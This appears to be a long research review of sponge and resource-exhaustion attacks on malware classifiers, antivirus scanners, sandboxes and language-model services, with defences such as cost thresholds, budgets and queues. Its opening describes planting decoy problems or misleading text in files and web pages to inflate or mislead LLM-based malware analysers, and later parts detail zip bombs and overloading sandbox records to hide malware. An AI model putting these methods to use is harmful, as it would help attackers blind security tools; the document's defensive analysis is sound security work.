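A language model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and obfuscated programs can exceed it. *CREBench* (2026), a test of how well language models reverse-engineer cryptographic programs, left out professional obfuscation tools partly because their output is often too long to fit. According to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), even large programs without obfuscation force a trade-off between using fewer tokens and showing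 the model more of the program. The window limits the computation in each step, but the agent then has to either read the program in parts, which takes more steps, or judge it from an incomplete view, a weakness MalConv shares.

The decoy problems that Kumar and colleagues planted in web pages might work here too, since an attacker can also choose text in a file. *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack in which such text misleads language-model malware analysers about whether a file is malicious, so the text can evidently reach the model. A decoy that added 6,000 to 7,000 reasoning tokens, as on o1, would cost 6 to 7 cents at $10 per million tokens. This would roughly triple the price of a 3-cent analysis but add only about a third to a 20-cent one. These estimates assume that the analyser uses a reasoning model and that the model attempts the decoy, neither of which is certain.

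### What researchers have tried so far

Searches of preprints for sponge, latency, availability and denial-of-service attacks turned up no sponge attack on a malware classifier, nor did searches for attacks on network intrusion detectors and language-model analysers. None of these searches was specific to Android, so they could have missed an attack on an Android classifier. But Gu and colleagues don't mention malware or intrusion detectors when they describe the scope of their 2026 survey, which ranges from driving systems to chatbots. More than five years after the prediction, it seems that nobody has published a sponge attack on a malware classifier.

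Searching is difficult partly because malware researchers use the word "availability" for something unrelated to running time. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines an availability attack as one that makes a classifier both miss more malware and raise more false alarms, until its verdicts are useless. This is close to what Rosenberg and colleagues call subversion.

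Researchers had thought of attacks on availability at the time of classification long before sponge examples. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) mentions them among the possible attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files, but dismisses them as "not currently considered to be of interest". This was reasonable because support vector machines usually do nearly the same amount of work for every input of a given format.

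Despite Crosby and Wallach's attack on Bro, work on learned network intrusion detectors has also concentrated on wrong answers. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) describes attacks on trained detectors mainly as evasion. *TANTRA* (2021) changes the pauses between an attacker's packets to resemble those in normal traffic, so the detector misses the attack but runs as fast as before.

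The closest precedent may be a 2017 study by Stevens and others, which predates the prediction. It found security bugs in three programs, including Malheur, which groups unknown malware by its behaviour. Rosenberg and colleagues, who cite the study, say that an attacker could use bugs of this kind to crash or hang a learning system, but they don't say which of the programs would hang. A hang caused by a bug would look much like a sponge attack to the operator, but a programmer can fix the bug. A sponge example instead makes correct code do the computationally intensive work it was written to do.

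### Is it still a matter of time?

The main reason to doubt the prediction is that malware authors already have a better method, which is to evade the scanner. Evasion gets the file to its victim, whereas exhausting the scanner helps the attacker only if something else gets through. Evasion often works. Košťál and Jureček report that 98.35% of their altered files in one collection evaded EMBER's classifier, although it had recognised only 42.1% of the originals. They also cite claims that a tool called MalwareTotal evaded two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time. Other tools did far worse against commercial products, with one succeeding only 2.3% of the time on average. Even so, an author whose file fails to evade a scanner will probably try a better evasion tool before trying to exhaust the scanner.

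The models in traditional scanners are also poor targets. Security classifiers usually have to answer in real time, as Rosenberg and colleagues say, so their designers choose models that need little computation, such as trees and fixed-length networks. These models also take about the same time for every file. Anyone who only wants to overload a scanner can attack its unpacker or flood it with files, without knowing anything about machine learning.

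In other respects, a file suits such an attack better than a picture or a sentence. The image attacks had to keep their changes small so that a person wouldn't notice them. Users don't look at a program's bytes, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that adding many strings to a file is no more visible to them than adding a few. The attacker also chooses the size of the file. An attacker who only wants to clog the scanner doesn't need the program to still work, which is the requirement that makes evasion laborious.

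Language models change the balance most. When Rosenberg and colleagues wrote, the learned part of a scanner was its fastest part. In a system like Project Ire, the model directs the whole analysis, and its work grows with the file's contents. Microsoft planned to use the system inside Defender, its antivirus product, which scans more than a billion devices a month, though only a tiny share of the scanned files would reach such an agent. If the prediction comes true, it will probably be in these agents, through files that keep an agent reading rather than ones that make a network's activations denser.

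A company could settle this without an attack paper by running its own analyser on a large collection of ordinary files, grouping them by size and comparing the slowest with the average. The published figures are mostly not enough to settle it, because MalCVE and LAMD give average prices and MARS gives median times. The average could be 3 cents even if a few files cost several dollars each.

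## Security tools that ran out of time or space

The software around malware classifiers has been running out of time, memory and disk space for at least 25 years. It unpacks archives, parses documents, runs suspicious programs in sandboxes and stores records of what they did. Most of that work involves no machine learning.

### Archive bombs

Antivirus programs have to open archives because there may be malware inside, so a zip bomb can overload a scanner before any user touches the file. In June 2001, Weber (2001), in *Antivirus scanner DoS with zip archives*, a post to a security mailing list, warned that a 42 KB file called 42.zip "kills most email virus checker". The file contains zip files inside zip files. According to Fifield (2019), in *A better zip bomb*, it unpacks to 4.5 million gigabytes if a program opens all six layers, but to only 0.6 MB if the program stops after the first.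 (The Register's *DoS risk from Zip of death attacks on AV software?*, a news report from July 2001, mentions 42 KB files that unpack to 16 GB, which is far too low if it means 42.zip.)

Weber advised administrators to limit the resources each scanning thread could use. Nexus (2001), another poster in the same discussion, had run a mail filter whose scanning engine could time out on a simple PDF file and kill the whole service. Nexus recommended quarantining any file whose scan timed out and alerting the administrator.

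Desktop scanners had the same weakness. A 2004 post, *Multiple Antivirus Scanners DoS attack*, lists two versions of Norton Antivirus and two McAfee products that stalled when a user scanned a compressed archive and the software tried to unpack all of it.

For years, limiting the number of nested layers was a good defence. DEFLATE, the usual compression method for zip files, can't shrink data by more than a factor of 1,032, so one layer of a 42 KB archive could hold at most about 43 MB. Fifield then got around the compression limit. One of his archives is 42 KB but unpacks to 5.5 GB in a single step, and a 10 MB archive unpacks to 281,000 GB. If an ordinary 42 KB archive holds 150 KB of data, Fifield's gives a scanner about 36,000 times as much to read. No sponge example comes close to that factor, although a scanner with a size limit would stop long before reading all the data.

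In another mailing-list post, *clamav*, Böck (2019) reported testing Fifield's examples on ClamAV, a free antivirus engine that Cisco maintains and that often scans incoming mail. Processor use jumped and scans took extremely long. In the version that runs continuously as a server, cancelling the scan didn't stop the work, and he couldn't shut the server down cleanly.

According to the ClamAV (2019) release notes, someone immediately found a way around the developers' first fix, so the next version limited each scan to two minutes. In an October 2019 bug report, Lefeuvre (2019) described scanning Fifield's 42 KB archive twice with this version. The first scan ran for 120.8 seconds and returned "OK", while the second identified the file as a bomb. The time limit had stopped the first scan, but the scanner reported the file as clean without having finished checking it.

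ClamAV's server scans up to ten files at once by default, so one file every 12 seconds would keep it completely busy if each took the full two minutes to scan. At 42 KB per file, that is 3.5 KB a second, less than a dial-up modem can send. If an ordinary file takes a tenth of a second, k can still reach 1,200.

### Parsing bugs that a time limit missed

A time limit only works if the program checks the clock during the slow step. Several parts of ClamAV evidently didn't check it, seven years after the limit was added. The November 2026 release notes (ClamAV, 2026) listed ten numbered vulnerabilities, five of which let a file exhaust the scanner's time, memory or storage.

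One of the five, CVE-2026-76414, concerned Microsoft's compiled help files. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws.) If entries in a help file's internal directory led back to each other, the scanner followed them forever. The flaw affected versions up to 1.5.4, nearly all of which had the two-minute limit.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-76416, let a malformed InstallShield archive (a software installer format) tie up one of the scanner's workers. The developers fixed it by checking the archive's file table and applying the time limit to the code that handles the format. In July, they had fixed a different flaw in handling the same format, CVE-2026-20216, which dated back to 2009 and let an archive bypass the limit on unpacked data and fill the scanner's temporary storage. In March, ClamAV (2026) had fixed a possible infinite loop on some JPEG files.

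ClamAV finds malware mainly by comparing files with known patterns, so these flaws are not evidence of how long a learned model takes to run. But a learned classifier that relied on the same parsers would have the same problem, because a parser that never finished would not supply the features it needs.

ClamAV also had a flaw in how it handled PE files, the format in the prediction by Rosenberg and colleagues. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-20213* describes how a crafted PE file could make the parser write outside its memory buffer and end the scanning process. This doesn't fulfil the prediction, which was about files that take very long to classify, but a crash also delays mail that is waiting for a scan.

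### When the record of an attack is too big to read

The record a sandbox keeps is another weak point. *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (Gkritsis, 2026), a master's thesis from Athens, tested 13 security products with programs that produced too much recorded activity.

After a security product collects events, it converts them into structured text, stores the text in a database and displays it to an analyst. Each of these later steps limits size or nesting depth, but the collection step often has no limit. Many products store each process's record inside the record of the process that started it, so a long chain of processes produces a deeply nested record that some databases and conversion programs reject.

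Gkritsis measures the damage by what the analyst can still see:

visibility = malicious actions shown to the analyst / malicious actions in the program's activity

If a program performs four malicious actions and the report shows one, visibility is 0.25. Gkritsis calls it "denial of analysis" when visibility falls below a chosen threshold while the malicious program keeps running normally. The test programs started a very large number of processes and then did something security products should recognise, such as giving a remote computer control of the machine.

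| Product | Purpose | What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEv2 | Sandbox | Reports had no behaviour in them, or were missing | The database and the conversion step rejected the record |
| Cuckoo | Sandbox | Reports were empty or froze the browser | The record was too big to display |
| Triage | Sandbox | Malicious steps were missing from the report | Unconfirmed |
| Velociraptor | Investigating computers after an attack | Collection stopped, or the display failed | One oversized row of data, and a limit on message size |
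| Wazuh | Monitoring computers | Alerts came late or not at all | Full queues and lack of memory |

On CAPEv2, all seven listed runs with a time limit of 60 to 120 seconds gave a normal report, but only one of the six with a limit of 180 seconds or more did. The database accepts records of up to 16 MB and 100 levels of nesting. The rejected reports whose sizes are given were only 2.4 to 3.7 MB, so nesting depth was probably the problem. An analyst who ran a suspicious program for longer to see more of its behaviour could have ended up with an empty report.

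Cuckoo collected the events correctly, but its web page became slow when the data reached about 20 MB, stopped responding at 34 MB and crashed the browser tab at 51 MB. Gkritsis had used Cuckoo's storage limit to calculate the depth at which it would fail, but the browser failed first, at less than a thousandth of that depth.

Velociraptor's developers confirmed that their software put the entire process tree into one row, and in September 2025 they limited the number of entries. In another test, Velociraptor captured all the processes but couldn't show them because the message to the display was 8.7 MB, over the 4.2 MB limit. An analyst who knew to look in the raw data could still find the evidence.

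Wazuh flagged the program when the number of processes was low or moderate. Above a certain number, the alerts disappeared while the program continued to run, and at still higher numbers the machine ran out of memory. Wazuh kept running throughout, so an administrator would have had little reason to suspect that alerts were missing.

The evidence is weaker for the commercial sandboxes because Gkritsis could only observe them from outside. Triage scored a sample 1 out of 10, which means harmless, although the sample had opened a connection for remote control. Gkritsis assumes that event collection crashed, but the vendor disclosed no details. Another sandbox, Threat Zone, classified the sample as benign but showed no clear sign of a breakdown, so it may simply have failed to recognise the program.

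The thesis states that seven products failed, but its table of results marks eight as failing. The extra one may be VirusTotal, a service that runs many other companies' tools, including CAPEv2. Leaving it out would give seven failures among 12 products and would also explain the total of 792 experiments, since Gkritsis tried 66 samples on each product (66 × 12 = 792).

Three of the flaws, in CAPEv2, Triage and orjson, received CVE numbers. A fourth number, for Cuckoo, was still pending in January 2026. Orjson, a software library that many programs outside security also use to convert data into text, could crash on deeply nested data.

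Five products resisted. Four were endpoint products, which protect the computers people work on: Microsoft Defender and products from Bitdefender, Kaspersky and WatchGuard. Most stopped the program early, and some vendors explained that their software treats a sudden burst of new processes as an attack in itself. Gkritsis points out that this doesn't prove they can handle a huge record, because they never had to. A sandbox can't easily copy this defence because it has to let the program run. Bitdefender's endpoint product stopped the program, while the company's sandbox gave a verdict without showing what the program had done.

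These failures could affect a classifier that judges programs by their behaviour, although none of them came from a slow model and Gkritsis didn't measure how long any classifier took. Such a classifier would receive the same truncated record as the analyst. If the record is empty, the program looks as if it did nothing, so the classifier would finish faster than usual and probably call the program harmless. Exhausting one part of a system can therefore cause a wrong answer in another, even if the model works as intended.

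Gkritsis proposes storing large records in pieces, so that one oversized part doesn't destroy the whole report, and adding a standard marker wherever the software has cut something. Gkritsis doesn't test either proposal in the thesis. The marker seems especially useful because it would let an analyst or a classifier tell a program that did little from one whose record is incomplete.

### What a scanner reports at its limit

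Antivirus engines have a similar problem when they stop early. According to ClamAV's *clamd.conf*, the manual for its server settings, the main limits in version 1.5.3 are:

| Limit | Default | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scan time | 2 minutes | All work on one file |
| Scan size | 400 MB | The file plus everything unpacked from it |
| File size | 100 MB | Any single file, including one inside an archive |
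| Depth | 17 levels | Archives within archives |
| Number of files | 10,000 | Files inside one archive or document |

A scanner needs several limits because each one misses some decompression bombs. The six layers of 42.zip are well within the depth limit, but the archive would soon reach the limit on scan size. Fifield's 42 KB archive has only one layer and should reach the scan-size limit after the scanner has processed about 7% of its contents. The scan size counts data at every layer, so a 1 MB archive that holds one 1 MB file counts as 2 MB.

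When a scan reaches a limit, ClamAV alerts the user only if the AlertExceedsMax setting is on. It is off by default, so the result can look like a clean scan. Snyder's *Adds missing clamscan --max-scantime documentation* includes help text for ClamAV's command-line scanner that describes files exceeding the time limit as "skipped and assumed clean".

With the setting on, ClamAV reports that the file exceeded a limit but counts it as infected. In December 2025, a user whose scan hit the time limit saw an alert about scan size and a summary with one infected file. In a reply on the users' mailing list, *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV*, Snyder explained that ClamAV can record an alert for each limit but normally reports only one. The same unfinished scan can count as clean or infected depending on one setting, and neither result makes it clear that the rest of the file was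 not scanned.

Warden, a commercial product that uses ClamAV as its engine, has the same default limits on scan time and scan size as ClamAV. Danami's *Scanning Limits* notes that Warden's time limit "currently only affects the scan time of ZIP archives". The help-file and InstallShield flaws also showed that the time limit didn't cover every kind of file. Warden doesn't scan files above its size limit.

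### Failing open or closed at a mail gateway

A mail gateway that fails open delivers messages it couldn't finish scanning, including any malware in them. One that fails closed holds those messages back, but then anyone who can overload the scanner can stop mail delivery.

Mail tolerates delay well, so failing closed is usually the better choice for a gateway. ClamAV's mail filter does this by default when it can't reach a scanner, a connection times out or it receives a reply it can't interpret. According to the filter's manual, it defers the message by returning a temporary failure to the sending server. That server normally tries again later, so a short outage delays legitimate mail without losing it.

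Retries can also prolong an attack. Suppose a message makes the scanner fail after two minutes every time, and the sending server retries every half hour for five days. This one message would cause 240 scans and use eight hours of scanning time. Quarantining the message after a few failures would be safer, as Nexus recommended for timeouts in 2001, but ClamAV's filter doesn't offer quarantine for failed scans.

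The default settings also leave a gap. The filter defers a message when the scanner returns an error or no answer, but a scan that reaches its limit can return "OK", as in Lefeuvre's test. The filter would then presumably deliver the message as clean. Turning on AlertExceedsMax should close most of this gap, because the filter quarantines infected messages by default.

That setting also blocks harmless files. The British government's website, GOV.UK, treats an uploaded file that exceeds a scan limit as infected. *Local virus scanning with ClamAV*, a guide for its developers, gives raising the limit as the likely fix and links to three times the team changed its settings. Each increase lets more legitimate files through, but also raises the maximum resources a hostile file can consume. Failing closed is therefore easier to maintain if the limits are generous enough for ordinary files and a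 person can release harmless files that still exceed them.

### Failing open or closed on a desktop

On a desktop, a scanner may have to check a file each time a program opens it, while the user waits. If the scanner blocked every file it couldn't finish checking, one error could block a user's document or a file the operating system needs. ClamAV's manual warns of "unwanted system behaviour" for this reason. By default, its desktop scanner doesn't block files, and when an administrator turns blocking on, it still allows access to a file after a scanning error.

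The limits are also much tighter than on a server. By default, the desktop scanner skips files larger than 5 MB and waits at most five seconds each time it tries to connect to the scanning server or exchange data with it. If a scan takes longer than that, the desktop scanner presumably treats it as an error and opens the file. An attacker would then need a file that takes only a few seconds to scan, rather than two minutes.

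Failing open is more reasonable on a desktop if another product watches what programs do after they start. The endpoint products in Gkritsis's tests stopped the program while it was running, so they could also catch malware that an earlier scan had missed. A second scan with the same engine would offer less protection, because the file would probably exhaust the engine again. Administrators could also set the scanner to fail closed only for newly downloaded programs, since users can usually wait a few minutes to install something new, but the computer may not start if its system files are blocked.

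## Limiting what one input can cost

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a defence for neural networks that works much like a virus scanner's time limit. Before deployment, the operator measures how much time or energy the model uses on each of a set of natural inputs, then sets a cut-off threshold. Any input that exceeds the threshold gets an error message. The limit doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it also works against methods that no one has thought of yet.

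### What a cut-off threshold guarantees

Let T be the threshold, as a multiple of the ordinary mean cost, and p the share of attack inputs. The mean cost per input is then at most

1 + p(T − 1)

If T is 3 and 1% of inputs are hostile, the mean can't exceed 1.02 times normal. An attacker would need to supply half of all inputs to double it.

The limit reduces delays even more. On the same single machine, which ordinary requests keep busy 20% of the time, the average wait grows about 800-fold if 1% of requests take 200 times as long as the rest. If the machine abandons those requests at 3 times the ordinary time, the wait grows by about 9%.

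However, the service also refuses every legitimate input above the limit. How many it refuses depends on how often legitimate inputs need unusually large amounts of computation. Suppose the computation per input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so most inputs need a moderate amount and a few need far more. The table compares a service where the amount varies little between inputs (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm) with one where it varies a lot (a standard deviation of 1).

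| Limit, as a multiple of the mean | Legitimate inputs refused, low variation | Legitimate inputs refused, high variation | Highest mean cost with 1% attack inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72% | 5.5% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.026% | 1.7% | 1.04 |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 0.25% | 1.09 |
| 20 | practically none | 0.024% | 1.19 |

In the high-variation service, raising the limit from 3 to 10 reduces refusals from 1 in 18 to 1 in 400, but it lets an attack with 1% of the traffic add 9% to the mean instead of 2%. The higher limit is clearly better if the concern is the electricity bill. Delay is more sensitive to the attack, and in the single-machine example a limit of 10 would let the same attack double the average wait.

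An operator can set the limit from an acceptable refusal rate. To refuse 1 in 1,000 legitimate inputs, the operator sets it at the amount of computation that 99.9% of legitimate inputs stay below. A sample of 1,000 inputs contains only about one above that point, so a reliable estimate needs perhaps 100,000. The operator should also check which inputs exceed the limit. If they are all long contracts, or texts in a language that the tokeniser splits into many pieces, one group of customers would get nearly all the errors.

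The limit on computation should grow with the size of the input. If a translator accepts up to 10,000 characters and gives every input the limit needed for the longest texts, a 50-character input can use 200 times the computation it normally needs. Basing the limit on characters is stricter than basing it on input tokens, because garbled text has about four times as many tokens as English of the same length.

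A limit on tokens or operations, unlike a limit on time, isn't affected by server load. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring time or energy, but every request takes longer on an overloaded server. A limit in seconds would then start to reject ordinary requests, so an attacker could use the defence itself to deny service.

### Where a threshold helps

A threshold is most useful for models that generate text. With the 2018 German translator, a threshold of 3 times the normal time would have stopped a sponge example after about 0.8 seconds instead of 7.25. The same threshold would not have stopped the sponge examples for CoLA and MNLI, which used at most 2.2 times the normal energy.

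For image classifiers, natural and hostile inputs are too similar in energy use for a threshold to separate them. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues estimated how much energy two networks used on a chip that skips zeros, as a share of what the chip would use without skipping.

| Network and pictures | Natural images, lowest to highest | Genetic algorithm, mean | Nearly blank images, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
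| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.96% to 88.30% | 87.71% | 88.46% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 85.03% to 88.81% | 88.28% | 89.47% |
| MobileNet v2, CIFAR-10 | 79.51% to 83.22% | 81.33% | 80.32% |
| MobileNet v2, Tiny ImageNet | 78.90% to 81.87% | 80.36% | 81.17% |

Only the nearly blank images on ResNet-18 used more energy than every natural image, and by less than one percentage point. A threshold that accepted all natural images would let nearly all the attack images through, and blocking the rest would save almost no energy.

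### Designing for the worst case

Shumailov and colleagues consider a cut-off often sufficient against attacks that drain a battery, but not for a self-driving car, which still needs to detect what is in front of it when its vision system stops processing a frame early. They say such a system must be designed for worst-case performance, with a fallback if necessary. Draft safety standards at the time called for a car that could not interpret its surroundings to slow to a stop in its lane and alert the driver. However, an attacker who wants the car to stop could exploit a predictable fallback like this.

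An operator can buy enough hardware to process even the most demanding input on time. Much of that hardware is idle on an ordinary day, but the energy used per input stays low. Alternatively, the operator can make every input use as much energy as the worst case, so that an attacker cannot raise energy use per input. If an ordinary input uses a fraction r of the worst-case energy, this permanently multiplies the energy bill by 1/r, the same increase an attack would cause if it made up all the traffic.

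Fixing the input size is one way to equalise the computation each input takes. If texts average 128 tokens and a service pads them all to 512, it does about four times as much work as it needs to. It also has to cut off anything longer, so attackers can place malicious code past the cutoff, where it won't be scanned. Padding to the nearest of several sizes, such as 128, 256 and 512, wastes less computation, and the amount each input takes still depends on a length that the operator can see.

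Hardware that doesn't skip zeros removes an image classifier's energy gap between ordinary and sponge inputs. Shumailov and colleagues give Google's TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, as an example, and call for research into how much such hardware reduces the risk. By their figures, giving up zero-skipping would increase energy use by 15% to 41%, depending on the network, which is far more than their sponge images did. It therefore makes sense only where predictable timing matters more than energy. Running every layer of the early-exit network in the earlier example for every input would multiply the computation by 2.8, and making a translator always write its maximum output would be very wasteful.

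### Calculating an upper bound

An operator who keeps zero-skipping can calculate how many activations could ever be non-zero. Shumailov and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of values each pixel can take and works out the possible range of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1, and a unit computes

2x₁ − 3x₂ − 2.5

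The highest possible value is 2 − 0 − 2.5 = −0.5. ReLU therefore makes this unit zero for every image, so the chip can always skip it. If the constant were +0.5 instead of −2.5, the highest value would be 2.5 and the method would count the unit as possibly non-zero.

The result can be too high because the method treats units separately. For example, one unit might compute x₁ − x₂ and another x₂ − x₁. Either can be positive, but not both for the same image. An overestimate is safe for planning, though it may lead the operator to buy more hardware than any input could require.

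The bound is more useful for some networks than for others. For the three ResNets and MobileNet v2, it allows between 98.1% and 99.8% of values to be non-zero, which is little better than assuming that the chip can skip nothing. For DenseNet-121, the bound is 82.9%. Natural images reach 80.4% on that network and L-BFGS sponge images reach 82.6%, so the attack came very close to the limit. Since the energy saved is roughly proportional to the share of zeros, no image should take more than about 4% more energy than a natural one. Without the bound, the operator would have to allow for 32% more.

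These bounds assume full numerical precision. Shumailov and colleagues note that chips often use lower precision, which would reduce the maximum density. Pruning also reduces it but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

No such calculation limits how much text a model will write. As Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out, without a token limit the output could in principle go on forever, so the limit determines the worst case.

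Operators can also search for resource-intensive inputs. Shumailov and colleagues recommend using sponge examples routinely in safety testing, partly because such inputs can occur by accident. A search finds inputs that the system must be able to handle, but it can't prove that no others use more resources.

### Rate limits and budgets

As Shumailov and colleagues point out, a limit on the number of requests doesn't restrict how much computation each one requires. Suppose the limit is 60 requests a minute and an ordinary request takes 0.1 seconds of machine time. A customer sending ordinary requests at the limit uses 6 seconds of machine time per minute, or a tenth of one machine. An attacker whose requests each take 30 times as long uses 180 seconds, which keeps three machines busy.

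A budget limits each customer's machine time instead. With a limit of 6 seconds per minute, the attacker can send only two of these requests a minute and would need 30 times as many accounts to do the same damage.

The service doesn't know how much processing time a request will take until it has finished, so a customer could send 50 slow requests at once, before the system has deducted the first from their allowance. To prevent this, the service can reserve the maximum time for each request in advance and return any unused time afterward. But if an ordinary request takes 0.1 seconds and the cut-off is 10 times that, each request reserves a full second. A customer with a 6-second allowance can then run only six requests at a time, even if they are all ordinary.

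Budgets also depend on attributing usage to the right person. When an attacker plants a decoy problem in a web page, the extra reasoning counts against the budget of the user whose software read the page. That user may run out, although the service stays available to everyone else. A mail gateway, by contrast, scans messages from strangers who have no account to count the work against.

### Separate queues for slow inputs

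A service can also keep slow requests from delaying fast ones. In the single-machine example, suppose the machine stops any request after twice the ordinary time and passes it to a second machine, which starts it over. If 1% of requests take 200 times as long as the rest, the average wait on the first machine grows by only about 3%.

The second machine is then busy 40% of the time. If the attacker's share rises to 2.5%, that machine is always busy and its queue keeps growing. Ordinary requests still wait only 8% longer than before the attack, but legitimate slow requests are stuck behind the hostile ones. The second machine therefore needs its own cut-off, and budgets for its users would also help.

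### Caching and screening

A cache prevents an attacker from reusing one successful input, but if Azure was using one, it didn't stop the attack on Azure. A cache that matches only exact repeats will also miss an input with one changed character.

Caching is another optimisation that mainly helps average inputs. Suppose the service answers 30% of ordinary requests from the cache in almost no processing time. The mean processing time for ordinary requests falls to 70% of its previous value, so an attack input that used to take 30 times the mean now takes about 43 times the mean. The operator's total bill is still lower with the cache, but hardware bought for the new average would be easier to overload.

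Screening is meant to identify inputs that need a lot of computation before the model runs on them. Counting tokens takes very little computation and catches much garbled text. A limit of 2,000 characters allows about 500 tokens of English but up to 2,000 tokens of random characters, whereas a limit of 500 tokens applies the same cap to both. The service could also reject texts with an unusually high number of tokens per character, though this would affect program code, chemical names and languages that the tokeniser's dictionary covers poorly.

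Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest checking what share of tokens the tokeniser marks as unknown. This would probably miss the original sponge examples, because a modern tokeniser can split a string full of slashes into many tokens without marking any as unknown. The number of tokens per character is a better signal. Neither measure would flag a decoy problem in plain English.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also say that a defence has to use fewer resources than the attack it prevents. If 1% of inputs are attacks, they raise mean resource use by 29% at k = 30 and by 0.03% at k = 1.03. A check that added 1% to the resources used on every input could easily save more than it used on a translator, but on an image classifier it would use over 30 times as much as the attack.

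### Current guidance

OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of security risks, recommends many of these measures for applications built on language models in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The entry cites the sponge paper and advises developers to limit input size, set user quotas, stop long operations, cap the number of queued actions and prevent any one user or request from taking too many resources. It also recommends graceful degradation, or keeping part of a service running under heavy load instead of letting all of it fail.

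The OWASP entry names no thresholds and doesn't rank its 15 recommendations. Several of them, such as watermarking a model's output, address copying of the model more than its running costs. It also recommends adversarial training, which made image networks and object detectors considerably less accurate. Kiribuchi and colleagues call OWASP's list practical and clear but say it gives limited insight into how attacks work.

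OWASP (2026) used thousands of recorded incidents as well as expert opinion to rank the risks in its latest LLM Top 10. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, the biggest climb on the list. Incident data counted for only 25% of the ranking, so the rise may partly reflect voters' concerns.

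Citadelo reports that limits on requests are not enough on their own, as Shumailov and colleagues also wrote in 2021. It recommends cost controls that count tokens, hard caps on spending, and circuit breakers, which stop an agent that loops or keeps delegating work. If each agent can start three others, down to four levels below the first, one request could lead to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. If each writes 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, the request costs $12.10. Limiting delegation to two levels below the first agent leaves 13 agents and a maximum cost of $1.30. A $1 spending cap would limit the cost however the agents were arranged, but a legitimate task that needed $1.20 would stop after spending $1 and might produce nothing.

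NIST's voluntary guidance mainly classifies attacks. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks under predictive AI (models that classify or forecast) and not under generative AI, although the largest measured increases come from models that generate text. A decoy in a web page would count as indirect prompt injection, which is listed under generative AI as a threat to availability. The taxonomy has sections on mitigations for evasion and privacy attacks, but no section devoted to energy-latency attacks. NIST also doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

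### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that processing stops at 3 times the ordinary resource use can aim for 2.9 times. The input gets a normal answer instead of an error, which makes the attack harder to notice, but its resource use still can't exceed the limit. Attackers can also use the limit to make other people's requests fail, for example by planting a decoy that makes every request that reads it run out of tokens.

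Screening offers no such guarantee, because an attacker may find an input that passes the check but still takes a lot of computation. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe a defence, DefQ, that coarsens an image before the network processes it. Its designers chose how much to coarsen each level of detail by analysing images from one attack, DeepSloth. DefQ works against DeepSloth, but Brachemi Meftah and colleagues say its effect on other attacks is uncertain. They also call it the only defence proposed so far, although the original sponge paper had already proposed a cut-off threshold.

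Research on language models is also at an early stage, according to Zhang's (2026) survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, which is meant as a foundation for work on mitigation. The genetic algorithm from the sponge paper would be a simple way to test any screening rule. The tester would assume the attacker knows the rule, score every string that fails it as zero, and rerun the search to see how much the strings that pass can still increase resource use.
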